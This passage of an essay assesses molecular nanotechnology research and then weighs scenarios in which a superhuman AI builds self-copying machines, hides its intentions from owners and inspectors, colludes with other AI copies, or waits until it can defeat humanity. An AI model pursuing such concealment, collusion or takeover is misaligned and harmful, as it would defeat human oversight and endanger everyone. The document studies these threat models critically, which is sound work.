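Smalley's last objection, that the list of workable reactions would be "very, very short", still holds. The list now has about four entries: removing a hydrogen atom, adding two carbons to silicon, adding two carbons to the carbon already there, and removing a silicon atom. CBN chose a well-understood surface on which such reactions had a good chance of working. It has not reported building diamond, a gear or any moving part this way.

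Moriarty's predictions have held up rather well. About twenty years earlier, he had named hydrogen-covered silicon as one of two surfaces likely to allow a limited number of steps. According to another participant in the discussion on Soft Machines, he also doubted that anyone would remove hydrogen, deposit carbon and repeat the process several times within five years. It took about twenty. In 2005 Moriarty also criticised Freitas's scheme for building with diamond, and Freitas is now a co-author of the experiments on silicon.

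Most of Jones's objections remain untested, because the experiments have no moving parts beyond the microscope. They include no gears that could rub together, no motor, and no sealed factory taking in raw material. The cold also removes much of the difficulty he stressed most. An arm at 4 K wobbles about a ninth as much as at room temperature, by the formula above, ignoring quantum effects that set a minimum.

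Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology* quotes Jones's claim that the importance of devices that work only in the cold and in a vacuum would be "virtually nil". Biostasis replies that chip factories use vacuum chambers and controlled conditions to make products that work on an ordinary desk. This is a good answer if the products are solid objects such as computer chips. It is much weaker if the factory has to make the moving parts of another factory, because those parts would have to work in the second factory's conditions, and cooling a large plant to 4 K would be enormously expensive.

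### From eighteen atoms to a kilogram

If each step succeeds with probability $p$, and nobody repairs the failures, then $n$ steps in a row all succeed with probability

$$P = p^n.$$

Multiplying the four measured success rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the eight-carbon pattern on the first attempt. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, a nine-unit pattern has a roughly even chance of being perfect. A hundred steps would all succeed about once in 1,400 attempts, and two hundred steps about once in two million.

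CBN's figure of 93% means one failure in 14, compared with at most one in 1,000 for the ribosome. A cell can also destroy a faulty protein and make another, because it has millions of ribosomes surrounded by raw material.

Repair changes the arithmetic a great deal. Suppose that the operators can detect and fix a fraction $r$ of the failures. The chance of finishing is then

$$P = \bigl[1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr]^n.$$

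With $p$ still at 93%, operators who fixed nine failures out of ten would have an even chance of completing a hundred steps. A million steps would still produce only a speck far too small to see, and to have the same chance of completing them, the operators could miss no more than about one failure in 100,000. Better tools would relax that requirement, and a design with spare parts could tolerate some defects.

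When a step left an unwanted silicon atom on the surface, Blue and colleagues found it in the image and removed it with another tool, which they call "a preliminary form of error correction". With the redesigned tool, they made structures that required removing about ten silicon atoms in sequence, while the older tool had a limit of about five operations. They have not shown that they can remove carbon that has bonded in the wrong place, which building with carbon would require.

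Even if every step succeeded, quantity would still be a problem. At two atoms a step, building a kilogram of carbon would take about 2.5 × 10²⁵ steps. CBN's operators take an image after every approach and sometimes need several approaches for one reaction. Even if a microscope could complete a step every second, building the kilogram would take more than 50 million times the age of the universe.

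Drexler's plan avoids this by having machines make more machines, but CBN has no such machines. Chemists make its tool molecules in glassware, and the silicon parts are made by ordinary chip-making methods. The apparatus cannot produce any of its own components, so doubling the output would require buying a second microscope and hiring people to run it. The fears of war and grey goo depend on exponential growth, which has not begun, and these experiments do not show how to start it.

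Better software might speed up the work at each microscope. Moriarty told an interviewer that he hoped people would be able, by 2040, to tell a computer what nanostructure they wanted and leave the details to it. In 2026, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, reported using AI to guide the placement of molecules. Aiming a tool, reading the image and deciding whether to try again are repetitive jobs that suit a computer, and automating them would let a laboratory collect thousands of results where CBN has collected hundreds. It is harder to say whether a much more capable AI could quickly finish the rest of the work, which includes extending the list of reactions, finding a way to reload the tools and getting a great many of them working at once.

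## Could a superhuman AI develop nanotechnology quickly and use it against people?

The forecasts for molecular machines mostly assume that people do the research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI, argues that a superhuman AI might invent the machines much faster, within days or months, and then use them to kill everyone. Such an AI would outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science and engineering.

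Yudkowsky (2008) made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in the same Oxford book as Phoenix and Treder's on nanotechnology. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human brain would do more than 19,000 years of thinking in a week. People would seem to it to move at the speed of plants, so it would want what he called "rapid infrastructure", a way to act on the physical world on a large scale and at its own pace. Molecular nanotechnology would suit it because the machines work fast and can make more of themselves. In his sketch, the AI designs some simple molecular machines, gets people who don't know their purpose to make them, and uses them to build better ones. He imagined that this might take about a week, but wrote that it was only a plan he had happened to think of.

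Yudkowsky returned to the scenario in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. That version is blunter and ends with everybody on Earth dying at the same moment. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's story of an AI takeover doesn't involve nanofactories, but its website makes the technical case for them in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. Their best guess there is that a superhuman AI could develop the technology, because the work "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge".

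### What "lower bound" means

Yudkowsky calls the scenario a lower bound. He predicts that an AI would do something at least as effective, though not necessarily this particular thing, because a mind much cleverer than his would find any plan he can find, and probably better ones. Similarly, someone who sees a way to win a chess game in five moves can be confident that a grandmaster in the same position would need no more than five.

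But that confidence is justified only if the five-move win works. If the amateur has overlooked a defence, the position may still be winning, but the plan is no longer a reason to think so.

Yudkowsky's case also relies on two minimum estimates that are easy to confuse, one of how well finished machines would perform and one of how quickly an AI could get to them from today's laboratories. Drexler's *Nanosystems* provides the first, using designs chosen because they were easy to analyse. It also has a section on ways of getting to such machines, but it doesn't calculate how long they would take a superhuman AI.

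For the scenario to happen as he describes it, five things have to be true:

- physics allows machines that are much better than living cells;
- a clever enough mind can design them mostly from theory;
- the designs need few experiments, or experiments that the AI can do very quickly;
- nobody notices the work in time to stop it;
- the AI wants to do it.

The most detailed outside check was titotal's *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). Yudkowsky had called the machines "diamondoid bacteria", a phrase titotal could not find any scientist using. Titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist who simulates matter at the nanoscale, but who claimed no special expertise in molecular machines and asked Philip Moriarty about the experiments. Titotal guessed that at the current rate of research Drexler's kind of factory would take at least sixty years, if it ever came, and that even a very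 advanced AI would probably have to wait for years of laboratory work. Titotal described research on building with diamond as "fairly dead" and reported that nobody had yet been able to place a pair of carbon atoms at a chosen spot on a diamond surface. Since then CBN's researchers have placed carbon on silicon, though not on diamond.

Titotal also pointed out that supporters have been far too optimistic before. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010".

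### How much better than biology?

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with algae, which show that small, self-copying, solar-powered factories are possible. An alga can be as small as a thousandth of a millimetre across. It runs on sunlight and usually copies itself in ten to twenty hours, though one recently developed strain takes just over two.

They then argue that cells fall far short of what physics permits, because evolution is a poor designer. It can keep a change only if the change helps straight away. Suppose that an improvement needs five new genes at once and that each is present in a tenth of the population. All five will occur together in one organism in every

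$$\frac{1}{0.1^5} = 100{,}000,$$

which is too rarely for natural selection to favour the combination. An engineer can simply change five things at once. A freely rotating wheel is useless without a bearing, and a bearing is useless without a wheel, and Yudkowsky and Soares know of only three cases in which evolution has produced the pair, all of them in molecular machinery.

To show how much room there might be, they use a design for an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas worked out on paper in 1998 and that nobody has built. The cell would be a microscopic pressure tank made of diamond or sapphire, and would deliver 236 times as much oxygen to the body as the same volume of real cells. They accept that this exact design might well fail.

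Yudkowsky and Soares also admire a 1959 calculation by the physicist Richard Feynman, who allowed 100 atoms for each bit of information and concluded that all the books in the world would fit into a speck an eighth of a millimetre wide. They treat this as a success for reasoning from physics, and it was a remarkable forecast of the direction of progress. But by their own figures, the storage element of a two-terabyte memory card holds a fifty-seventh as much information and is nearly five times as wide, which makes it about 6,000 times less dense than Feynman's speck. Miniaturising computers has been one of the best-funded engineering efforts in history, yet after 67 years this card is still well short of a density that Feynman considered a safe estimate.

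Yudkowsky's favourite short explanation of why cells are weak is that something like static cling holds proteins together, whereas covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, hold diamond together. This explanation started a long argument. Titotal objected in a second post, *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, that covalent bonds run along the backbone of every protein. The weaker forces mostly hold the chain in its folded shape.

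Yudkowsky replied that a structure is only as strong as its weakest joint, so steel beams fastened together with sticky tape hold only as well as the tape. He admitted that this doesn't explain why bone is weaker than diamond, since its bonds are about as strong and the difference comes mainly from bone's irregular structure.

Other people in the discussion showed that both sides had oversimplified strength. Diamond is very hard to crush or scratch, but it is brittle. One participant looked up toughness, which measures how well a material resists cracking, and found values of 2 to 4 for bone and about 2 for ordinary diamond. Yudkowsky said he hadn't expected that. Specially structured diamond can reach about 26, so an engineer could still make a material much tougher than bone. A physicist estimated that the best possible carbon material would outperform bone, tooth or spider silk by less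 than a factor of ten, although a covalent bond can be a hundred times as strong as the forces that fold a protein.

Yudkowsky is right that evolution left room for improvement, but much less than a comparison of single bonds suggests. Weak bonds are also useful because they let an enzyme hold a molecule loosely, help it react and let it go. CBN's tools have to break a strong bond every time they put something down. A mechanism made of stiff, strongly bonded parts is more precise, but it can't release molecules as easily.

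The two sides disagree less about whether better machines are possible than the tone of their argument suggests. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who debated titotal in the comments, gave about an 80% chance that a self-copying, general-purpose nanofactory could be made of diamondoid, while titotal gave it 0 to 10%. When they allowed any material, Kokotajlo went up to 95%, and titotal was more than 95% sure that something self-replicating and "more impressive than bacteria" was possible, but had no idea how much more impressive. Both were far more confident than the field as a whole, since Open Philanthropy had found "little consensus" on whether APM was feasible.

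Yudkowsky also wrote in the same discussion that he now mostly talks about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" makes people worry that nobody knows how to build diamond one piece at a time. This looser claim is easier to defend, but *Nanosystems* supports it less, because its calculations are about stiff, diamond-like parts. Another commenter, Muireall, explained that without that stiffness, parts drift into place, each step sometimes fails, and the machine needs a system of repair and recycling, so it ends up a lot like a cell.

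### Can anyone design the machines from theory?

Physicists know the equations that govern chemical bonds, so in principle a computer could predict any reaction without a laboratory. Titotal's main objection is the cost. Exact solutions are out of reach for all but the smallest systems, because the work grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Researchers therefore use approximations, and the more accurate ones quickly become expensive as the number of atoms $N$ increases. In their standard forms, the usual workhorse, density functional theory, and the method that chemists treat as a benchmark for accuracy have costs that grow roughly as

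$$C_{\text{workhorse}} \propto N^3, \qquad C_{\text{benchmark}} \propto N^7.$$

Simulating 1,000 atoms instead of 10 therefore multiplies the computation required by a million with the workhorse method and by a hundred trillion with the benchmark method. Titotal reports that a high-quality simulation can take days or weeks on a cluster of supercomputers. A superhuman AI would find better approximations, but it would still have to know where they fail.

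Titotal gives the example of a tool that the Nanofactory Collaboration designed on computers to place a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. In the first simulations, a version containing germanium failed four times out of five, and one containing silicon failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium version succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation. Titotal found this hard to believe, since the carbon would have had to end up in the less stable position on every attempt. The disagreement couldn't be settled because nobody had tried the tool on real diamond.

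CBN's calculations for silicon had also slightly favoured the outcome that turned out to be rare, but the margin was probably smaller than the error in the calculations.

A good engineer would avoid reactions as finely balanced as that. For Yudkowsky's argument to hold, an AI only has to find a set of reactions with wide safety margins and build everything from those, without predicting every reaction correctly. CBN's redesigned tool suggests that such reactions exist, but the chemists developed it only after the earlier tool had not worked as expected in the laboratory.

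Protein folding provides the best evidence for Yudkowsky's view. His early versions of the scenario required the AI to predict how proteins fold, and critics asked how even a superintelligence could do that without planet-sized computers. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them. It learned patterns from known proteins instead of solving the quantum equations. Titotal's argument about computing requirements shows that brute-force calculation won't work, but AlphaFold suggests there may be a shortcut.

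However, AlphaFold's shortcut depended on training data from about 170,000 protein structures, which experimenters had determined over roughly half a century, and from the sequences of many more proteins. CBN's published success rates for placing and removing atoms come from about 740 attempts at eight operations, all on silicon. An AI might learn more from those results than any chemist has, but it would have to guess at most of the reactions that a factory needs. Predicting a protein's shape is also easier than designing a working machine. People who design new proteins with AI still usually make a batch of candidates and test which ones work.

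AI has also become very good at pure reasoning. By late 2026, AI systems had proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, and it would be rash to assume that a lack of ingenuity will limit an even stronger system. Anyone who thought in 2023 that the hard part of nanotechnology was having enough good ideas should now take Yudkowsky's scenario more seriously.

A proof is unusual, though, because a computer can check every step without any new information from outside. An AI can try a million approaches and discard the ones that fail, using only electricity. Games are similar. *AGI Ruin* begins its list with AlphaZero, a program that passed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, and titotal replies that a scientist can't run a hundred thousand experiments a minute. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that training an AI through a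 million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would be too expensive, so the AI would have to carry over abilities learned elsewhere. Skill at design may well carry over, but an AI can learn how carbon behaves next to a particular defect on a particular surface only from a measurement or from a calculation good enough to replace one.

### How much laboratory work could an AI avoid?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that fast thinking cannot remove every delay. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip with two hours on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, but no car can cut it below an hour.

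The same arithmetic works for research. If a project needs $W$ years of thinking and $L$ years of laboratory work, and an AI speeds these up by factors of $s$ and $e$, the project takes

$$T = \frac{W}{s} + \frac{L}{e}.$$

Suppose, as an illustration, that titotal's sixty years were split evenly between thinking and laboratory work. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman AI to think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person, so the thirty years of thinking would take about a day, but the thirty years of laboratory work would remain. To finish within a year, the AI would have to speed up the laboratory work thirtyfold, and thinking even faster would hardly help.

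Some of that speed-up would be easy to get, because Titotal's estimate was for a field in which hardly anyone worked, and a hundred laboratories would get more done than one. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could also find the answer in old data, replace a slow test with a quicker one, or run many rough tests at once and interpret the results by thinking harder. They add that it could build better instruments, or make something that would work whichever of its ten best guesses was right.

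Their examples support this to different degrees. The Human Genome Project was supposed to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but finished two years early and $300 million under budget. They emphasise that most of the mapping happened in the last two years, once the methods and equipment had improved. That is a fair example of researchers removing a bottleneck, but doing so took many very capable people about eleven years and a great deal of money.

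They also discuss Einstein's theory of gravity. By their count, astronomers took eight years to check its prediction of how far the Sun bends starlight, which they did during the eclipse of 1919. They argue that this delay held nobody up, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Their case is slightly stronger than they make it, because the prediction Einstein published in 1911, eight years before the eclipse, was too small by a factor of two. He corrected it in 1915 by reasoning, before anyone had measured the effect. But gravity is unusually well suited to this kind of reasoning, because one short set of equations covers every star and planet. A chemist working on a real surface has to deal with stray atoms, defects and a tip whose shape may change from one day to the next.

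They use space probes as their example of what people do when testing is expensive. Engineers can't repair a probe near Jupiter, so they work extremely hard to get it right before launch, and they often succeed. But they also build it from parts already tested on the ground, often for years. The first molecular factory would have very few parts like that.

Moriarty told titotal that his group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of the surface. On silicon, a researcher can often repair a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so the researcher has to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Little of this work requires genius, and a cleverer experimenter would still have to wait for samples to heat up and cool down. Titotal adds that much of practical research is working out what went wrong with the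 last attempt.

According to titotal, the AI would be slowed down either way. If it relies on people to run the laboratory, the work goes at human speed. If it doesn't, it needs an automated laboratory, which people would first have to build, and that would probably take more than a few years.

Kokotajlo disagreed. He thought that people could serve as hands while the AIs directed everything they did, which would be much faster than ordinary research. He also thought that a specialised automated laboratory might take less than a year to build, or a couple of years at most. He was imagining a million superhuman AIs with an entire country working for them, which he thought could do many times more research on the subject than humanity has ever done. Since nobody knows how much research is necessary, he guessed that there was about a 50% chance this would be enough. He admitted that he had made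 the number up, and said that titotal had done the same.

His reasoning is sensible, but the answer depends on what is scarce. Suppose the effort needed might be anywhere from today's total to a million times as much, with each tenfold step equally likely. If the AIs can do a thousand times as much of whatever is scarce, they cover three of the six steps and have an even chance of succeeding. If laboratory work is scarce and they can do only ten times as much of it, the chance falls to one in six. Kokotajlo thought good ideas would be easy to come by and was unsure whether experimental data or computing power would be the scarcer resource. Titotal expected it to be experiments.

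Ben Snodin, who has studied advanced nanotechnology as a possible source of extreme risk, took a position between them. He thought the machines were so hard to build that they would come fairly late among the inventions of a world with superhuman AI, though that might still be soon in calendar time.

Both sides have mostly argued from examples, but researchers could gather some direct evidence. Since 1994, protein researchers have tested prediction methods in a regular competition where entrants predict shapes that experimenters have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 demonstrated its accuracy there. Chemists could run a similar test for reactions like CBN's by asking an AI to predict how often each one will succeed before anybody tries it. The case for designing from theory would be much stronger if the predictions stayed accurate on new surfaces and with new tools, but if the AI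 needed new measurements every time the surface changed, that would support titotal's view.

It would also help to know how many attempts researchers need to get each new reaction working, especially if that number fell sharply as AI improved. Another useful measure is how long an automated laboratory takes to get from an AI's request to a result, and how much of that time it spends waiting for a person, a delivery or a repair. For future technologies in general, Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, recommends picking a specific machine, stating exactly what the AI can do and what equipment it has, and then estimating how long the work would take. For a nanofactory, people would have to write down how many experiments they expect and how long each one would last.

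The premise that an AI would need few experiments is currently the least well supported of the five. AI has become much stronger since 2023, mainly at tasks where a computer can check the answer. That progress reduces the time needed for thinking, but the time needed for laboratory work is still uncertain by a factor of perhaps a hundred.

### Would anyone notice?

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the people who make the first machines do not know what they are making. Titotal thought humanity would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping such a project if someone looked for it.

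The more experiments a project needs, the harder it is to hide. One or two deliveries could easily escape attention, but a hundred laboratories would have suppliers, technicians, inspectors and bills, and any of the staff might become suspicious. To stay hidden, an AI would have to do less laboratory work, so it would need even better theory. Kokotajlo accepted that covert work would be significantly harder, and said he hadn't assumed secrecy. Titotal then asked whether nobody in Kokotajlo's imagined obedient country would warn the rest of the world.

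There is reason to be less confident than titotal about detection. CBN was already working on mechanosynthesis in 2023, yet titotal, a physicist who had gone looking for that kind of research, concluded that it had more or less stopped. CBN's patents were public at the time.

The other reason is that an AI might not have to conceal the work. *AGI Ruin* includes among its dangerous cases an AI whose owners have explicitly authorised it to build molecular machines, which they might want for medicine or computing. The AI would then have staff, money and equipment, and would only need to hide what it intended to do at the end. Inspectors could visit every laboratory and still miss the danger if they couldn't understand the designs. Authorisation makes the scenario more plausible in one way, because the AI could run as many experiments as it liked. But people would also know such machines were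 coming, and could insist on understanding each stage before paying for the next.

### Why would an AI want to?

An AI wouldn't have to hate people to use nanotechnology against them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He argues that an AI with almost any ambitious goal will do better with more matter and energy, and with nobody able to switch it off. It would therefore have a reason to remove us, and no reason to spare us unless its goals included human welfare in the right way.

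Yudkowsky keeps returning to molecular machines, even though there are simpler ways to kill people, partly because an AI depends on people to supply its computers with electricity and spare parts. In the discussion of protein bonds, he wrote that an AI "needs its own manufacturing infrastructure" before killing them. Self-copying factories could serve as both a weapon and a replacement for the human economy. Without a replacement, a successful attack would eventually destroy the AI too, so an AI that planned ahead would wait until it had one.

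Some people who disagree with Yudkowsky about much else accept this part of his argument. Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, replied to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He begins by agreeing that there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and permanently take power away from humanity. He thinks this is much more likely than people destroying themselves with dangerous physical technologies.

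Titotal doubted that a million superhuman AIs would cooperate, because they would presumably have different goals and some might reveal the others' plan to people in return for an advantage. This would be a real obstacle if the AIs came from rival developers, but less of one if they were copies of a single system, as Kokotajlo expected, because copies might have the same goals.

No one can learn from chemistry what an AI will want, and an AI that cared about people would find the same machines just as useful. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected that a friendly AI with molecular nanotechnology would be powerful enough to eliminate disease.

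## Does the case for AI catastrophe depend on nanotechnology?

People who discuss Yudkowsky's scenario often fail to distinguish the claim that a superhuman AI could kill everyone with nanotechnology from the broader claim that it could do so by some means. The broader claim might be true even if assemblers are impossible.

How much nanotechnology matters depends on how good the alternatives are. Take an AI that has already set out to kill everyone. Let $n$ be the chance that nanotechnology would give it a way to do so, and $o$ the chance that something else would. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is

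$$1-(1-n)(1-o),$$

and a proof that the machines are impossible would lower it by $n(1-o)$. Suppose $n$ is 30%. For someone who puts $o$ at 90%, the total would fall from 93% to 90%, which hardly matters. For someone who puts $o$ at 5%, it would fall from about 34% to 5%. (An AI that was good enough at one route would probably be good at the others too, which makes the fall smaller.) So the people with most reason to care about Drexler's chemistry are those who think civilisation is otherwise hard to destroy.

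### Hundreds of millions of workers

Holden Karnofsky made the clearest case for AI catastrophe without exotic technology in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on the blog Cold Takes in 2022. Karnofsky helped to run Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic. By "defeat" he means that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. He first summarises what he calls the "standard" argument, in which an AI much cleverer than any human invents overwhelming weapons. Nanotechnology comes up only in a footnote, which points to a box about it on another blog. He then assumes an AI no cleverer than a skilled person working from home.

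His argument is about numbers. He supposes that training the first such AI takes 10³⁰ computer operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained it could then run a single copy for

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years},$$

or about 300 million copies for a year each. That is around 6% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more cheaply, so Karnofsky thinks there might soon be billions of them. He says we would be right to worry about that many skilled people on another planet who wanted to bring down civilisation, even if they could reach us only through the internet.

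The estimated number of AI copies is uncertain because it depends on how much computation training takes. If training took a thousandth as much, and running each copy took the same amount as before, the computers used for training could run only about 300,000 copies. Other computers could run more, and the lower training requirement would bring the AI sooner. But it might still take some years after the first human-level AI for AIs to rival humanity in numbers.

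The argument also depends on the AIs working together. A common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so none of them can overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies that this balance is no help if the AIs on every side are cooperating against people. That is correct, but it repeats the assumption, as he openly acknowledges, and he leaves the question of why AIs would cooperate to other posts. His version therefore needs no new chemistry, but a great many AIs would have to act together without people finding out in time, whereas one AI with a working nanofactory might not need allies.

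### What becomes harder without the machines

In Karnofsky's version, the AIs have to replace the human economy with ordinary robots and factories, rather than with the molecular machines Yudkowsky describes. The robots and factories need mines, power stations and spare parts, and building enough of them would probably take years, during which the AIs would still depend on people.

A slow build-up would leave time to react, but Karnofsky doubts that we would use it well. He expects that people would be building the robots for profit, and that the AIs would mostly behave until they had a real chance of winning. He compares this to a revolution, in which a population can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly. His argument is plausible, but governments sometimes stop revolutions, and a government worried about an AI revolt could limit how many robots and weapons AI controls.

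Only the arguments that depend on speed and surprise need nanotechnology, or something just as quick and easy to hide. One example is the scenario in *AGI Ruin* where everybody dies at the same moment. People could instead lose control of AI gradually and by ordinary means. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, said of superintelligence built without better alignment (better methods of giving AI the goals its developers intend), "I expect we will permanently lose control of it" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). He added that most people could then die, but he didn't mention a weapon and his argument doesn't require one.

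The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, falls somewhere between the two. *The Problem* (2024, last revised December 2025) sets out MIRI's position at length. MIRI expects a superhuman AI to favour "small-scale machinery (or engineered microorganisms)", because small things can build, experiment and attack much faster than large ones, though the section on how AI could destroy us never uses the word "nanotechnology". It adds that many plausible takeovers involve machines or organisms that copy themselves. These scenarios keep the two properties that made Drexler's machines frightening, but biology could supply them if hard machines turn out to be impossible.

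One of MIRI's claims still requires something very like a nanofactory. MIRI says that an AI building self-replicating machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable "within a few months", partly through waste heat. In Freitas's heat model, warming the planet by 19°C takes well over a thousand times as much power as humanity uses now, which is about eleven doublings from today's level. To fit those into three months, the machinery would have to double about every eight days. If it doubled once a year, which would already be astonishing for ordinary factories, the warming would take eleven years. Algae can double in less than a day, but they wouldn't produce the heat, because they run on sunlight that would mostly have warmed the planet anyway. Poisonous waste might do the damage sooner, but producing enough of it would also require an enormous industry.

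The timing matters because MIRI uses it to argue that we could not correct a mistake. When *The problem* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that it "effectively leans on very fast takeoff speeds", meaning a very quick jump from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. The commenter thought that a weaker conclusion, that AI is extremely dangerous and our survival uncertain, would be easier to defend. That conclusion would also depend less on whether nanotechnology works.

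### Nanotechnology in the catalogues of 2025 and 2026

Several recent publications list ways AI might cause a catastrophe. In May 2025, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, published a study of human extinction, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes at length. Two months later, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classified the ways AI could kill nearly everyone in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. In September 2026, the Associated Press surveyed the best-known scenarios in *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), which ABC News ran. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* is an older style of list, mostly about what people might do with very powerful AI.

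| Catalogue | Categories | Place of nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's study, in The Sociable | Nuclear war; pathogens; malicious geoengineering | Not one of the three threats examined |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Unintentional; intended by states, by institutions, by individuals, or by AI | Not named |
| Associated Press, in ABC News | Include nuclear winter, bioweapons, runaway AI and an AI takeover of the internet | Not one of these four |
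| Center on Long-Term Risk | Include war, decay and "non-anthropocentric disasters" | One of five examples of new weapons, under war |

In the 2008 survey, nanotechnology weapons tied with AI as the most likely cause of extinction. They now appear as an example in one list and no longer appear in the headings of the others.

RAND's omission of nanotechnology is the most important, because its researchers set out to test whether AI could kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, writes that his team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They chose three threats "commonly perceived as existential risks". Vermeer mentions nanotechnology once, as something people consider a near-certain killer "in the most extreme cases", and gives no reason for leaving it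 out.

The choice may follow from RAND's earlier work. For the US government, RAND (2024) had already assessed AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Vermeer's team examined the three hazards on that list, besides AI, that people can cause. However, RAND's campaign page *We must govern emerging technologies and guard against existential risks* includes nanotechnology, along with AI and biotechnology, among the technologies that need wise governance because of existential risk, though it doesn't specify which kind of nanotechnology.

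The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. They could not rule out pathogens, and they concluded that geoengineering was a true extinction threat, although they were unsure what AI would add to it. Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard but not impossible. By the arithmetic above, that makes the missing category more important. If the familiar routes are hard, a large share of the remaining risk could come from an unfamiliar one, and we can't estimate that share from a study of three threats.

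Vermeer's team also listed four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide from them, and a way to keep operating after people are gone. A nanofactory would mainly help with the second and fourth. But killing everyone is harder than taking control. An AI that only wanted control could leave survivors alone, or deal with them over centuries, and still have defeated humanity in Karnofsky's sense.

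Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman sort scenarios by who, if anyone, meant to kill, rather than by weapon. Their five categories therefore cover every possible case by definition, and a death by nanotechnology could fall into any of them. They apologise for some omissions, such as extinction through falling birth rates, but do not list nanotechnology among them. Robots or drones do most of the physical work in their stories. In the last story, the AIs eventually harvest living things, including people, as material for carbon-based successors. This resembles grey goo, but it happens after humanity has already lost.

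*AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026), a Claims Journal reprint of an Associated Press article, also describes a "runaway AI" scenario without saying what technology the AI would use. Its example is Bostrom's AI that turns the Earth into paper clip factories. Readers in 2003, when Bostrom wrote about it, could easily have assumed it would use molecular machines, since he had put their misuse at the top of his list of dangers the year before.

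None of these writers claims to have shown that nanotechnology can't work. Its absence from their arguments is weak evidence about whether the chemistry would work, but it shows that people can now make and discuss the case for AI catastrophe without nanotechnology.

### Is AI the new nanotechnology?

In *Techno-pipe dreams*, an essay in *Aeon*, the British science writer Philip Ball thinks that warnings about superhuman AI sound remarkably similar to earlier claims about nanotechnology. He recalls that at the end of the twentieth century, people expected both utopia and disaster to come from nanotechnology, not AI. Bill Joy feared grey goo, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that devices of the 2020s would make almost any physical product from cheap materials and information. The essay's subtitle is a warning not to be fooled again by Silicon Valley's "magical thinking".

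The warnings about AI do resemble the earlier ones about nanotechnology. Many of the same people were involved, and both times they argued that somebody would soon build what physics allows. Kurzweil's date is three years away and looks hopeless. Anyone who believed the forecasts of 2000 should be more careful about forecasts now, especially those that give a year.

However, nobody in 2000 had even a slow or unreliable assembler, so there was nothing to measure. More than a billion people now use AI, and researchers can test each new system against the last. Axios describes a year of "breathtaking leaps" in autonomy, hacking ability and speeding up AI research. Sceptics about assemblers could point out that the first step had not happened, but sceptics about AI have to argue that progress will stop or that further progress will not be dangerous.

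AI also differs from nanotechnology in its funding. Almost nobody paid for work on assemblers, so we can't infer much from their absence about whether a serious effort would have succeeded. Companies are spending enormous sums on AI with the stated aim of matching or exceeding human ability. They may not succeed, but they don't face the lack of funding that was one of the main reasons nanotechnology's forecasts failed.

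The comparison works better for the last step of the argument. An AI able to overthrow civilisation does not exist either, and the belief that AI could do so still rests on extrapolation. But we can't infer from one failed panic how often such extrapolations fail. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the same year, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs twelve years later. So the answer is reassuring or frightening depending on whether someone picks nanotechnology or nuclear weapons as the precedent.

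*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essay by a writer who studied nanotechnology at university and initially sided with Drexler, makes a subtler comparison. Nanotechnology was sold to the public as tiny machines placing atoms. That picture turned out to be wrong, but the underlying science succeeded through chemistry, producing the coloured crystals in television screens and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines. Companies could drop the word "nano" and keep selling these products. The US government had spent about $45 billion over a quarter of a century, and this steady funding allowed the research to continue after the original story faded.

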